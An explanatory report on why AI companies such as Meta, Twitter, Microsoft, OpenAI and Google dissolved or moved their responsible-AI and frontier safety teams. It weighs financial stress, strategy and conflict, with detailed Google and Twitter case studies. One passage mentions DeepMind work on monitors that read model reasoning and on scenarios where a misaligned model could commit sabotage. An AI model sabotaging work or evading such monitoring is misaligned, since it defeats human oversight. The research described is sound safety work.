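# Why AI companies dissolve their safety and responsible-AI teams: money, strategy or conflict

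## What the teams did, and three explanations for dissolving them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often employ small teams to foresee and prevent harm from it. A responsible-AI team looks for problems such as bias, misuse or unfairness in the company's AI products and helps the product teams fix them. A frontier safety team studies how to control the most capable AI models, or tests them for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Since 2022, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have laid off, dispersed or moved such teams.

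A team is dissolved when it stops existing as a unit with its own head and task, whether its members lose their jobs or move. If they keep their jobs and join other teams, the dissolution is a dispersal, which companies often call embedding or integration. A team that survives but answers to a different executive or division has changed its reporting line. Companies rarely explain these changes in more than a few sentences. Outsiders have mostly offered three explanations: the company was short of money, it had a new priority, or its leaders had fallen out with the team.

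### A working week

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, finds that researchers have written most about three responsible-AI tasks. Fairness testing checks whether a system gives systematically worse results to some social groups. Explainability work lets engineers and users see why a model produced an output. Documentation records how a team built and tested a model and, increasingly, which failures users reported afterwards. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts did much of this work on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular procedures and dedicated posts for engineers, designers and policy analysts.

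Responsible-AI staff spend much of their time persuading colleagues. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics at technology and consulting companies. One of these workers, given the pseudonym Dave, would find out whose opinion mattered in a product team and who needed to be present when he presented results. Another very rarely used the word "fairness" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. When there was no budget to relabel a faulty dataset, staff tried to persuade the product team to pay for it.

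Microsoft's ethics and society team designed a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a product might do harm, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team also wrote a memo warning that the company's image generator could imitate artists so closely that people could hardly tell the copies from the originals. The researchers' proposals included having the tool refuse prompts that named living artists. Employees say Microsoft did not adopt the proposals, but Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the concerns. Across the company, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week, along with more than 450 reviews of what the company calls sensitive uses.

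Frontier safety work is closer to laboratory research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their team's work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team builds systems that monitor AI agents, partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its members also study how models work internally and set up realistic situations in which a model with bad aims could commit sabotage. They contribute to risk assessments of new models and, less centrally, to safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's equivalent for catastrophic risks was its Preparedness team. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* divides that team's work into measuring what models can do, keeping safeguards adequate to the threat, and coordinating the staff who have to put the safeguards in place.

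A policy office, by contrast, writes the rules. Microsoft had the Office of Responsible AI alongside its ethics and society team. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The ethics and society team's job was to show them. The two roles overlap, since Microsoft's office also helps to review sensitive uses, and some teams are hard to classify. One is OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. OpenAI uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described the team's task as thinking about policies for the company and for society at large.

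### Why the work can delay a product

Responsible-AI teams tend to cause delay because product teams consult them late. Several interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that requests for review often came after engineers had trained the model and shortly before launch. Advice to collect new data, which would cause no trouble at the design stage, then leaves the product team rushing to make changes. Occasionally the responsible-AI team advises leaving AI out of the feature.

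Frontier safety teams are designed to be able to delay releases. In an advertisement for a head of Preparedness, OpenAI wrote that test results should "directly inform launch decisions". Microsoft checks centrally before release that teams have dealt with the risks. A filing in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, apparently Microsoft's, commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

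Platformer points out that a team that spells out risks in writing also creates a legal risk, because opponents can demand those documents in a lawsuit. Many of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe leaders pushing back when responsible-AI work costs money or delays a launch. Executives therefore always have a motive to want less of this work, so that motive alone cannot explain why a company acted in a particular month.

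### The cases

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability group (META, unrelated to the company Meta) worked to make the platform's algorithms fairer and more transparent, VentureBeat reported. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen of its members saying the layoffs had affected them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, dissolved two responsible-AI teams. Fortune (2022) covered the end of Responsible Innovation, and Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) covered the end of the Responsible AI team.

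Superalignment was a frontier safety team at OpenAI under Jan Leike. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his departure. Obsolete's *End of an Era* covers AGI Readiness. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) covers a merger of departments, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers Preparedness.

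| Company | Team | Date | Reported size (– = no figure) | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | Reported September 2022 | – | Fortune |
| Twitter | ML ethics team | November 2022 | About half a dozen members posted about the layoffs; no total | Gizmodo |
| Microsoft | Ethics and society | Reduced October 2022, ended March 2023 | About 30 in 2020; about 7 after October 2022 | Platformer |
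| Meta | Responsible AI | Reported November 2023 | – | Verdict |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | 2024; head's resignation reported 17 May | – | Goldman and Kahn; The Next Web |
| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | October 2024 | – | Obsolete; Meyer |
| OpenAI | Safety organization, merged with research | July 2026 | – | Stan |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | End of July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | – | The Next Web |

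The table omits Google because it is unclear whether a team there ended or only changed its reporting line. The same doubt applies to the OpenAI merger of July 2026.

### Three explanations, and one that resembles the first

One explanation is financial stress, which is a company's difficulty in covering its costs and debts from its income, cash and likely new funding. In this case, the company cut the team because it could not keep paying for everything it had. Elon Musk gave this kind of reason when he cut almost half of Twitter's workforce a week after taking over. He wrote that the company was losing more than $4 million a day and that there was no choice, The Quint reported.

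A company that can cover its costs may still cut them to raise profit or please investors, and from outside this cost discipline can look like a shortage of cash. Meta was still profitable when it closed its Responsible Innovation team, although its share price was slumping and its profits were shrinking, according to Fortune. The following March its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 10,000 further layoffs and argued that a leaner organization would carry out its highest priorities faster; the memo appears in Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. When a profitable company closes a team it could afford to keep, the decision is much better evidence of what it values than the same decision by a company running out of cash, which may have no means of keeping the team.

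Strategic reorganization means moving people or authority to serve a new product or research priority, regardless of the company's finances, and it can happen without layoffs. Internal conflict means a dispute between a team and the leadership over priorities, resources or trust that leads to departures or to the team's dissolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described something like this when he told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused mainly on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized".

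Each explanation leads one to expect different facts.

| | Timing | Who else goes | The staff | Where the money goes next | What leavers say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stress | Soon after losses, new debt or failed fundraising | Staff across the company, product teams included | Mostly laid off | Debts and running costs; little hiring | They complain about the layoffs, seldom about a dispute over their work |
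| Cost discipline | After a fall in profit or share price, or before a stock listing | Low-priority projects and posts that look redundant | Some laid off, some moved | Profit, or a favoured project | Leaders asked what the team was worth |
| Strategic reorganization | Around a product launch or a change of research direction | Neighbouring teams, which also move | Mostly dispersed | The new priority: hiring and computing capacity | The company was in a hurry and lost interest in slower work |
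| Internal conflict | After a refused request, a public quarrel or the head's resignation | Few outside the team and its allies | The head leaves, then others follow | Possibly the same field, under new leadership | Leaders broke promises, withheld resources or ignored warnings |

Timing is the weakest of these signs because AI companies release products so often that almost any dissolution will fall close to a launch. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, or one every three or four months, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Reorganizations are also common. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes an intern who had three different bosses in a three-month internship.

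Cuts to other teams help explain why a company dissolved its ethics team only if those other teams had no connection to ethics. VentureBeat reported that Meta's November 2022 layoffs eliminated an entire 50-person research group called Probability, which worked on statistical modelling, ranking, efficiency and chip design. Leaders who close a group like that are not just removing their critics.

Following a team's staff for long enough is a fairly good way to tell a layoff from a reorganization. Microsoft transferred most of its ethics and society team in October 2022 and laid off the rest about five months later, so the same case could have looked like a reorganization in the autumn and a layoff in the spring. Large new investments are strong evidence against financial stress, but they don't rule out conflict. Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI by the time it closed the team, according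 to Platformer.

Former employees are the best source on conflict, but also the most skewed. Those who leave angry have a reason to talk, and many others have signed agreements not to. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, which required contacting more than 150 professionals. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Silence from a dissolved team is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Those who do speak may have seen only part of what happened, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. Complaints can also fit more than one explanation. Robinson's objection to OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch could reflect a clash over values or simply a change in the company's strategy.

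### Two questions in one headline

A headline about a company scrapping its ethics team combines two separate questions: why the company was cutting or reorganizing at all, and why it chose this team when others stayed.

In an interview with Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*, Zvika Krieger, who had led responsible innovation at Meta, attributed the cuts to the economy. He added that such teams have to show more impact when budgets are tight, and that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because nobody wants to use a toxic platform. On his account, Meta was making cuts because of money, but it chose this team because of a judgment about the team's worth.

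Twitter cut half of its staff. If it had spread the cuts evenly, about half of the ML ethics team would have stayed, but it cut the whole team. Even if Musk's figure for the losses is right, the losses could explain why Twitter cut staff but not why it cut the entire team.

Leaders can also decide against a responsible-AI team without being hostile to it. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe these teams as severely understaffed and some of their posts as insecure, with leaders giving new hires to product development first. Many managers may not know the teams exist. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* asked product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company, and one of the six who replied had. Six replies are too few to generalise from, but a team that few managers have heard of will not have many people to defend it when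 leaders decide what to cut.

Leaders may also believe that the work will go better elsewhere. The Next Web's article on Preparedness sets out the case that a central team can become a place where warnings pile up unread, and that specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together. Microsoft gave a related justification in 2023, saying that it had increased the number of people in its product teams who apply its AI principles. This would explain why a central team looked redundant, but not why 10,000 people across the company were losing their jobs.

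Meyer put that Microsoft decision in the context of layoffs across the industry and the race to release AI products, which could both have contributed. Layoffs can force executives to cut something, and the race can then determine which team they cut. A reorganization can also start a conflict, and the resignations that follow can end the team. The hardest combination to detect is a general layoff that executives use to remove a team they already wanted gone, because the announcement will look just like one for an ordinary cost cut. One test of each suspected cause is whether the team would probably have survived without it. If Microsoft's team would have survived either the layoffs or the race alone, then both were causes.

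## Establishing what was cut: staff, task or reporting line, with Google as the example

Before asking why a company dissolved a team, one has to find out whether it did. Headline writers use "disbanded" for anything from layoffs to a new manager, and companies often dispute the word, as OpenAI does over its Preparedness team. It is safer to ignore the word and find out separately what happened to the team's people, task, budget and power to delay a release.

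A company may keep every employee on a team but drop the team's work, or lay off the specialists and give their tests to engineers. It may also keep the staff and the task but take away the team's say over launches, which a count of jobs would not show.

### What to check, and where

| What to establish | Questions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many were on the team? How many lost their jobs, moved or resigned? Who leads them now, and which executive does that person answer to? | Company spokespeople, public job profiles, posts by leavers, reporters who have seen internal emails |
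| Task | Which reviews or tests did the team carry out? Who carries them out now? | Annual responsibility reports, technical papers on new models, current employees |
| Budget | Did the team keep its posts, money and compute (processing capacity)? | Rarely public; job advertisements and former employees give hints |
| Power to delay a release | Did product teams have to consult the team? Who approves a launch now? | Published safety frameworks and governance reports, compared with what employees describe |

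Spokespeople are most useful on headcounts, because employees could easily contradict a false figure. They are usually vaguer about who will take over the work. The budget is hardest to establish, because a listed company publishes its profits but not what it spends on a team of 30.

### The split of January 2024

Google had a Responsible Innovation team, called RESIN, which was unrelated to the Meta team of the same name. Paresh Dave (2024), in WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, reported that its founder and head, Jen Gennai, had suddenly left the role in January and that Google had split the team of about 30 in two. Company spokesperson Brian Gabriel said about 90% of the team went to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, and 10% stayed where they were. That means roughly 27 people moved and 3 stayed.

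WIRED's sources knew of no layoffs, but the team lost two of its leading figures. Gennai's LinkedIn profile now listed her as an adviser, which the sources took as a sign that she would soon leave Google. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on AI ethics, went to the software company Salesforce. The staff who moved stayed within the global affairs division, which included both their old office and trust and safety.

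It is less clear what happened to the task. Google had set up the team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google algorithms to analyse drone footage. The team checked projects against the AI principles Google adopted after the protests. It carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, and over the years it had stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Gabriel said in general terms that the move would strengthen the work and extend it across the company, but declined to tell WIRED how Google would handle these reviews after the split. Some of the employees had not heard either.

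This is the closest of Google's reorganizations to a dissolution, because the team lost its leader and no longer existed as one unit. But if the 27 people kept doing the same reviews together under a new manager, even "dispersal" would be too strong a word. It is fairly clear what happened to the staff, but still unclear what happened to their task.

### Into DeepMind in 2024, out of it in 2026

Google had other responsible-AI staff in Google Research. In April 2023 the company merged Google Brain, its main AI research group, with the London laboratory DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, as Fortune (2023) reported.

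A year later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reversed that choice. In *Building for our AI future*, he told employees in April 2024 that the Responsible AI teams in Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He gave no headcount for either group.

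The April move changed the responsible-AI staff's reporting line, and it looks like a strategic reorganization. Under the same memo, the remaining model-building teams also moved from Research to DeepMind, so the responsible-AI staff were following the engineers whose work they checked. Pichai presented the changes as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. The reorganization also merged the company's device and platform divisions, and it did not single out the responsible-AI staff.

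In August 2026, news came that Google was making a move in the other direction, shifting an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs as part of a wider reorganization in early September (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). Some members of the team had asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, so the headline could be misread as meaning that all of DeepMind's safety researchers were leaving.

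Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. In this report's terms, the team did both frontier safety and responsible-AI work. The article also reports that team members feared their research would become less independent in global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions and spot threats. Google turned down the transfer requests.

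Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams across the company work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

These accounts all rely on one Wall Street Journal article by Erin Woo, who reviewed the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). The three outlets that repeat her report therefore do not independently confirm it. Google's statement is better corroboration, because the company defended the move and disputed only its effect. All of this coverage appeared before the transfer was due, and by early December 2026 there seemed to be no public account of how the team had fared since, so the staff's fears remain predictions.

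Google, by contrast, had already refused the transfers. The refusals suggest that it wanted to keep the team together, which would make this a change of reporting line rather than a dissolution. A less friendly reading is that refusing a transfer encourages people to resign. Figures on departures from the team this winter would help decide between the two readings.

### What changed between the two moves

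Google said the 2024 move would bring responsible-AI staff closer to the models, and the 2026 move would bring responsibility teams closer to one another. Either aim is reasonable, but in its statement Google did not explain why access to the model builders, which was worth a reorganization in 2024, mattered less two years later. It is also unclear how many of the 90 people had arrived in the 2024 move, so Google reversed its policy but may not have moved the same people back.

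DeepMind's leadership had changed a few weeks earlier. On 5 August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and now reports directly to Pichai. In his message to staff, published with Hassabis's in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of Gemini, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He did not mention a responsibility team, though such a short list may not be complete.

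Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, with its Gemini 3.5 Pro model months behind schedule. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three DeepMind engineers who thought the laboratory was losing its independence to headquarters in California. One said Google usually responds to underperformance with a huge reorganization. Google disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

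Strategic reorganization therefore seems the most likely explanation for the 2026 move. In the same months, DeepMind also faced open conflict over a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal, and Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over it in June, Nolan reports. Neither Google nor the objecting staff have publicly connected that dispute with the responsibility team's move. An undisclosed connection is possible, but so far there is no evidence for one. The responsibility team's known complaints are about the move itself, so that quarrel appears to be a consequence of the decision.

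Google's history is another reason not to read too much into any single move. The company had centralized its responsible-AI teams in February 2021 (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Conflict is a more plausible cause of that reorganization, because it came about two months after the bitter departure of Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead the company's ethical AI team. In 2022 Google moved RESIN into the compliance unit of global affairs and spoke of "more centralized governance". WIRED reported that some members already feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users, the same objection raised in 2026. By then Google had been gathering responsibility staff in global affairs for four years, and the April 2024 move into DeepMind looks like the exception.

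### Who can hold back a launch

RESIN's authority was limited even before the split. Every Google project had to pass a privacy review, but most teams could choose whether to ask for a review under the AI principles. RESIN could block some of what it reviewed, and its advice also shaped products. For example, after a RESIN review, Google limited Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat the chatbot as human.

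RESIN had already lost its role in reviewing the most advanced models. WIRED found that a technical paper from December 2023 assigned the ethical review of Gemini to a council inside DeepMind. The team's loss of influence therefore began at least a month before the January headline, and it started with the creation of Google DeepMind rather than with the split.

By 2026 the arrangement was more formal. Google's February *Progress Report* (2026) describes how DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other reviews cover the applications Google builds on those models. When the 90 people leave DeepMind, the staff who test models for biological or nuclear risks will no longer work in the same organization as the forum that approves their release.

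The move could weaken the team, as its staff fear, but it could also free them from answering to the executives who are trying to release Gemini on time. The staff reasonably worry about independence because a lobbying department benefits from reassuring findings, but so does a laboratory that has missed several deadlines. The effect of the move depends largely on whether the forum has to wait for the team's results before it approves a model, and this isn't clear from any account of the move.

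Counts of activity are a poor substitute for this information. Google reports that one of its testing groups, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with RESIN's 500 reviews in 2023 because the work was different. Red-team specialists try to make a system misbehave, whereas RESIN checked proposed products against a set of principles.

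### Alphabet's profits at the time

Google was not short of money at any of these dates. Alphabet earned $26.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024 (AP, 2024), up 33% from a year earlier (FXStreet, 2024), which implies about $19.8 billion in the third quarter of 2023. Both of the 2024 moves fell between those two results.

Alphabet announced net income of $112.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026 about a month before the news of the responsibility team's move. Much of that was a paper gain on its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter in company*. Operating income, which excludes such gains, is a better guide to what the business earns. 9to5Google's *Alphabet reports Q2 2026 revenue of $119.8 billion* (2026) puts it at $40.8 billion on revenue of $119.8 billion. Even if each of the 90 staff cost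 Google $1 million a year, not counting compute, the whole team would cost about as much in a year as Alphabet's operations earned in five hours that quarter.

That rules out financial stress. Cost-cutting is harder to rule out for January 2024, because Google had laid off thousands of people over the previous year and its advertising sales had become less dependable. But moving 27 people to another department does not save their salaries. Cost-cutting would be a serious explanation only if Google had later left their posts empty, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

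### The cases that stay out of the news

WIRED learned of the RESIN split from four people who spoke anonymously, and the 2026 move came out through an internal email. Many of the other known cases also came out because employees talked to a reporter or posted about losing their jobs, so the known cases are a poor sample of what happens to such teams.

In 2022 Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming platform, set up a responsible-AI team to examine its algorithms, and the team's principal product manager told streamers at the company's convention that Twitch was committed to leading in fair recommendations. In March 2023 Twitch laid off the whole team, a handful of people, in a round of cuts that eliminated about 400 of its 2,500 jobs, according to an article on the site Prasashan. Other employees who had worked on the subject moved to different topics, so Twitch seems to have dropped the task as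 well as the staff.

Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) reports that Twitch "folded" its AI ethics team, which could mean either closing it or merging it. The layoffs also eliminated about 15% of the staff who watch for abusive behaviour, compared with 16% of staff across the company. Twitch therefore cut its monitoring staff roughly in line with the company as a whole, but cut its AI ethics team by more. The team's small size makes this weaker evidence of a deliberate choice, because a manager looking for savings may well cut a group of four or five entirely or leave it alone.

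Both accounts of how the Twitch team ended rely on former employees. A Twitch spokesperson would not discuss the company's approach to AI, and pointed to a blog post in which the chief executive attributed the layoffs to the economy. If the former employees had kept quiet, outsiders might never have learned that the team was gone.

Smaller losses are even harder to see. A former employee of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said that its layoffs in the summer of 2022 included one of its few full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness, which derailed a new working group on the subject. Snap had no dedicated AI ethics team to disband, and the loss became public only months later, as a detail in the article about Twitch. Attrition is less visible still. If a team of 30 loses three people a year and replaces none of them, it will shrink by half in five years without any announcement.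 RESIN, which also had about 30 people, made the news although nobody was known to have lost a job.

Growth in oversight staff also goes unnoticed. Hundreds of other people were working on AI oversight at Google when RESIN split, and a new hire among them would not interest a reporter. Companies do mention growth when journalists ask about cuts. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was expanding its policy research, alignment, and trust and safety teams, but the article gave no numbers to check.

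A tally of known dissolutions therefore cannot show whether the industry employs more or fewer of these specialists than it did in 2022. It probably also overstates how common internal conflict is, because it leaves out transfers that nobody minded. To find out how often each cause leads to a dissolution, a researcher would have to list the teams that existed on a particular date and follow all of them, including the ones that grew.

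## Measuring financial stress: Twitter in 2022

Alphabet's earnings are high enough to rule out financial stress, but Twitter's finances need closer analysis. They were weak but manageable in April 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company. In early November, a week after the sale closed, he cut about half the staff and said he had no choice. Three standard indicators help test that claim.

### Free cash flow, interest coverage and runway

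Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus what it spends on equipment and other long-lived assets. A company with negative free cash flow covers the shortfall with savings, loans or investors' money. Interest coverage is operating earnings divided by the interest due on the company's debts. A ratio below 1 means the earnings are not enough to pay the interest. Runway is the number of months the company's cash will last if it keeps spending more than it takes in.

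| Indicator | Formula | For a listed company | For a private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations − capital spending | Quarterly and annual filings give both | Estimates from leaked documents, owners' remarks and outside data on sales |
| Interest coverage | Operating earnings ÷ interest due | Filings give both | Loan terms, if they become public, give the interest; the earnings are an estimate |
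| Runway in months | Cash ÷ monthly net spending | Filings give both | Both are estimates, unless the company discloses them |

These formulas leave out money that owners or investors may still put in. A start-up with eager investors can lose cash for years and be under less financial stress than a slightly profitable company with a large debt due next month.

Net profit, the figure in most headlines, is a worse guide. Twitter made a profit of $513 million in the first quarter of 2022, according to the data site Statfolio, but it also sold part of its business for about $1 billion that quarter and would probably have made a loss without the sale. In the second quarter it lost $270 million. Twitter blamed nervous advertisers and uncertainty over Musk's bid (Michigan Public, *Twitter reports a revenue drop, citing uncertainty over Musk deal*, 2022).

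Twitter went private just before the layoffs, and its last quarterly report covers the quarter that ended in June 2022. All later figures come from outside estimates, leaks or Musk's statements.

### Before the sale

According to Barchart, Twitter's operations brought in $633 million in 2021 and it spent $1,012 million on capital investment, leaving free cash flow of −$379 million. Free cash flow had fallen every year since 2018, when it was $856 million, partly because capital spending had doubled. The negative figure for 2021 came mostly from the fourth quarter, when operations used $528 million. Free cash flow was still negative in the first half of 2022, when operations brought in $156 million and Twitter spent $314 million on investment.

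Twitter was already losing cash before Musk owned it, but slowly. It had $2.2 billion at the end of 2021, enough to last almost six years at that year's rate of loss.

Twitter also paid little interest on its debt. The debt footnote in its last quarterly report, which CapEdge reproduces, lists $5.29 billion of notes with interest rates between 0 and 5%. Twitter paid $34.3 million in interest on them over six months, or about 1.3% a year.

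### What the purchase added

Musk bought Twitter through a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows part of the price and the acquired company has to repay the loan. He and his co-investors put up most of the $44 billion, and banks lent about $13 billion. The former investment banker Carl Tack told Texas Public Radio (2022) that "it's a loan to Twitter", not to Musk.

Much of the new debt in effect replaced older debt that carried lower interest rates. The sale gave holders of $3.6 billion of the old notes the right to demand repayment, and the merger agreement required Twitter to try to pay off the other $1.7 billion at the buyer's expense. In December Musk put the company's debt at $12.5 billion, which suggests that most of the old notes had been paid off.

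Twitter had paid $53.5 million in interest over the previous 12 months. Soon after the deal, the research firm CreditSights expected that to rise to about $900 million a year, and Bloomberg Intelligence expected between $750 million and $1 billion, according to an article on Magzter. The bank loan had a floating rate, set 4.75 percentage points above a benchmark that had risen by nearly 3 points by October, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. About $6 billion of the debt was to be in bonds, which leaves roughly $6.5 billion in loans, so the rise would have added almost $200 million a year in interest.

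Twitter's first interest payment, in January 2023, was an estimated $300 million, Gizmodo reported. If that covered three months, the annual bill was about $1.2 billion. Musk put it at around $1.5 billion, according to Ludlow (2023), *Despite outages and bankruptcy threats, Twitter could break even on cash flow*. The table below uses $1 billion, which is near the top of the early estimates but below what the first payment implies.

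| Indicator | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | −$379 million in 2021; −$159 million in the first half of 2022 | About −$1.3 billion a year if only the interest changed; −$3 billion in Musk's forecast for 2023 |
| Interest coverage | About 14 | About 0.8 |
| Runway | Almost 6 years | 9 or 10 months if only the interest changed; 4 months on Musk's forecast |

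The coverage figures start from a forecast in Fortune (2022) that Twitter would earn $1.43 billion in 2022 before interest, tax and depreciation, which is the loss in value of its equipment and other assets. Depreciation was about $670 million a year, leaving about $760 million to pay the interest. Lenders often don't subtract depreciation, and by their measure coverage fell from 27 to 1.4. Forecasts like this one usually also leave out the cost of pay in shares, which was $459 million in the first half of the year, so even the lower figures may overstate coverage.

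Some analysts forecast higher earnings. BNN Bloomberg cited a figure of $1.67 billion, but Twitter would still have been losing cash after $925 million of capital spending and the new interest. Twitter could easily pay its interest before the purchase, but on any of these forecasts it would struggle to do so afterward.

### Four million dollars a day

Musk claimed that Twitter was losing "over $4M/day", which is about $1.5 billion a year. Fortune (2022) noted that he gave no details. Another Fortune article (2022) cited an internal document, seen by Reuters, that put the loss at $3 million a day after counting all spending and revenue. Twitter's reported second-quarter loss also works out to $3 million a day, but that quarter came before the new debt.

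Musk's claim was about right, or only slightly high, according to a separate check using cash flow. Twitter's free cash flow was about −$0.9 million a day in the first half of 2022. Raising the annual interest bill from $53.5 million to $1 billion adds $2.6 million a day, for a total daily outflow of $3.5 million. If interest is $1.2 billion a year, as the January payment implies, the total is $4.0 million.

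However, Musk's post was misleading about the cause of the daily loss. At least three-quarters of the loss in that calculation is interest on money borrowed to buy the company, but a reader could easily have thought that Musk had inherited all of it from the previous management.

Musk's later figures were much worse. In December he said Twitter had been on track to spend $6.5 billion in 2023, including debt payments, against revenue of about $3 billion, with $1 billion in the bank (*Elon Musk expects Twitter to be ‘cash flow break-even’ next year*). He put the negative cash flow at $3 billion, although those rounded numbers give $3.5 billion. A shortfall of $3 billion a year is $8.2 million a day, twice what he had claimed in November.

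In April 2023 he explained the $3 billion gap. He said revenue had dropped from $4.5 billion to $3 billion and expenses had risen from $4.5 billion to $6 billion, leaving Twitter with "four months to live" (Fortune (2023)). By his figures, the company had previously been roughly breaking even. The $1.5 billion rise in expenses matches his figure for the annual debt payments, so the purchase created half of the gap and falling revenue the other half.

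Responsibility for the fall in revenue is harder to assign. Advertisers were cutting budgets in a weak economy, but many also left Twitter after Musk took over. Fortune (2023) cited estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower that the top ten advertisers spent $71 million in September and October 2022, but only $7.6 million in two months of early 2023. Most of that loss came after Musk announced the layoffs on 4 November 2022.

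Twitter's financial stress continued long after the 2022 layoffs. A week after them, Musk warned staff of possible bankruptcy (DW's *Musk warns of Twitter bankruptcy as executives quit* (2022)). In March 2023 he expected to break even within months, but in July he wrote that cash flow was still negative because of the debt and a drop of about 50% in advertising revenue. By August 2024 the loans were such a burden to the banks that Hetzner's *Elon Musk’s Twitter deal may be the worst leveraged buyout deal* (2024) compared the buyout with deals from the 2008 financial crisis.

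"No choice" was still an exaggeration. Twitter's owner was the richest man in the world and could have put in more money, as owners of struggling companies often do. He chose not to, with good reason, because the business was losing so much.

### The ML ethics team's work

Rumman Chowdhury joined Twitter in early 2021, when it bought her AI risk management start-up. She led the ML ethics team, which audited Twitter's algorithms for bias and unintended harm. Luca Belli, who co-founded the team, led its research (Tech Policy Press' *Luca Belli*).

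One of the algorithms it audited chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. The team found evidence of racial bias, and Twitter stopped using the algorithm. In the summer of 2021 Twitter also held an open competition, described in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, that paid outsiders to look for further faults in the algorithm. The winning entry showed that the algorithm preferred slim, young faces with light or warm skin. Other entrants found that it was biased against people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script.

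Chowdhury had borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where companies often pay outsiders who find weaknesses. She thought it would work for algorithmic bias because the people affected rarely know anyone at the company to complain to.

In October 2021 Twitter published a study comparing how far tweets from elected officials in seven countries spread in its algorithmically ranked timeline and in its chronological one. The tweets generally spread further in the ranked timeline. In every country except Germany, right-wing politicians gained more from it than left-wing ones. Right-leaning news outlets, most of them American, also gained more than left-leaning ones.

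The team could not say why. The ranking system might have favoured those tweets directly, or rewarded them for drawing more comments. In the second case, it was not obvious that Twitter should change anything. Chowdhury said she did not want the company to engineer what people said, but nobody wanted unfair political bias either.

Large technology companies rarely published unflattering results like this one. But Platformer warned in the same article, a year before the layoffs, that budget cuts or a reorganization can quickly end such teams.

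### The pause and the layoffs

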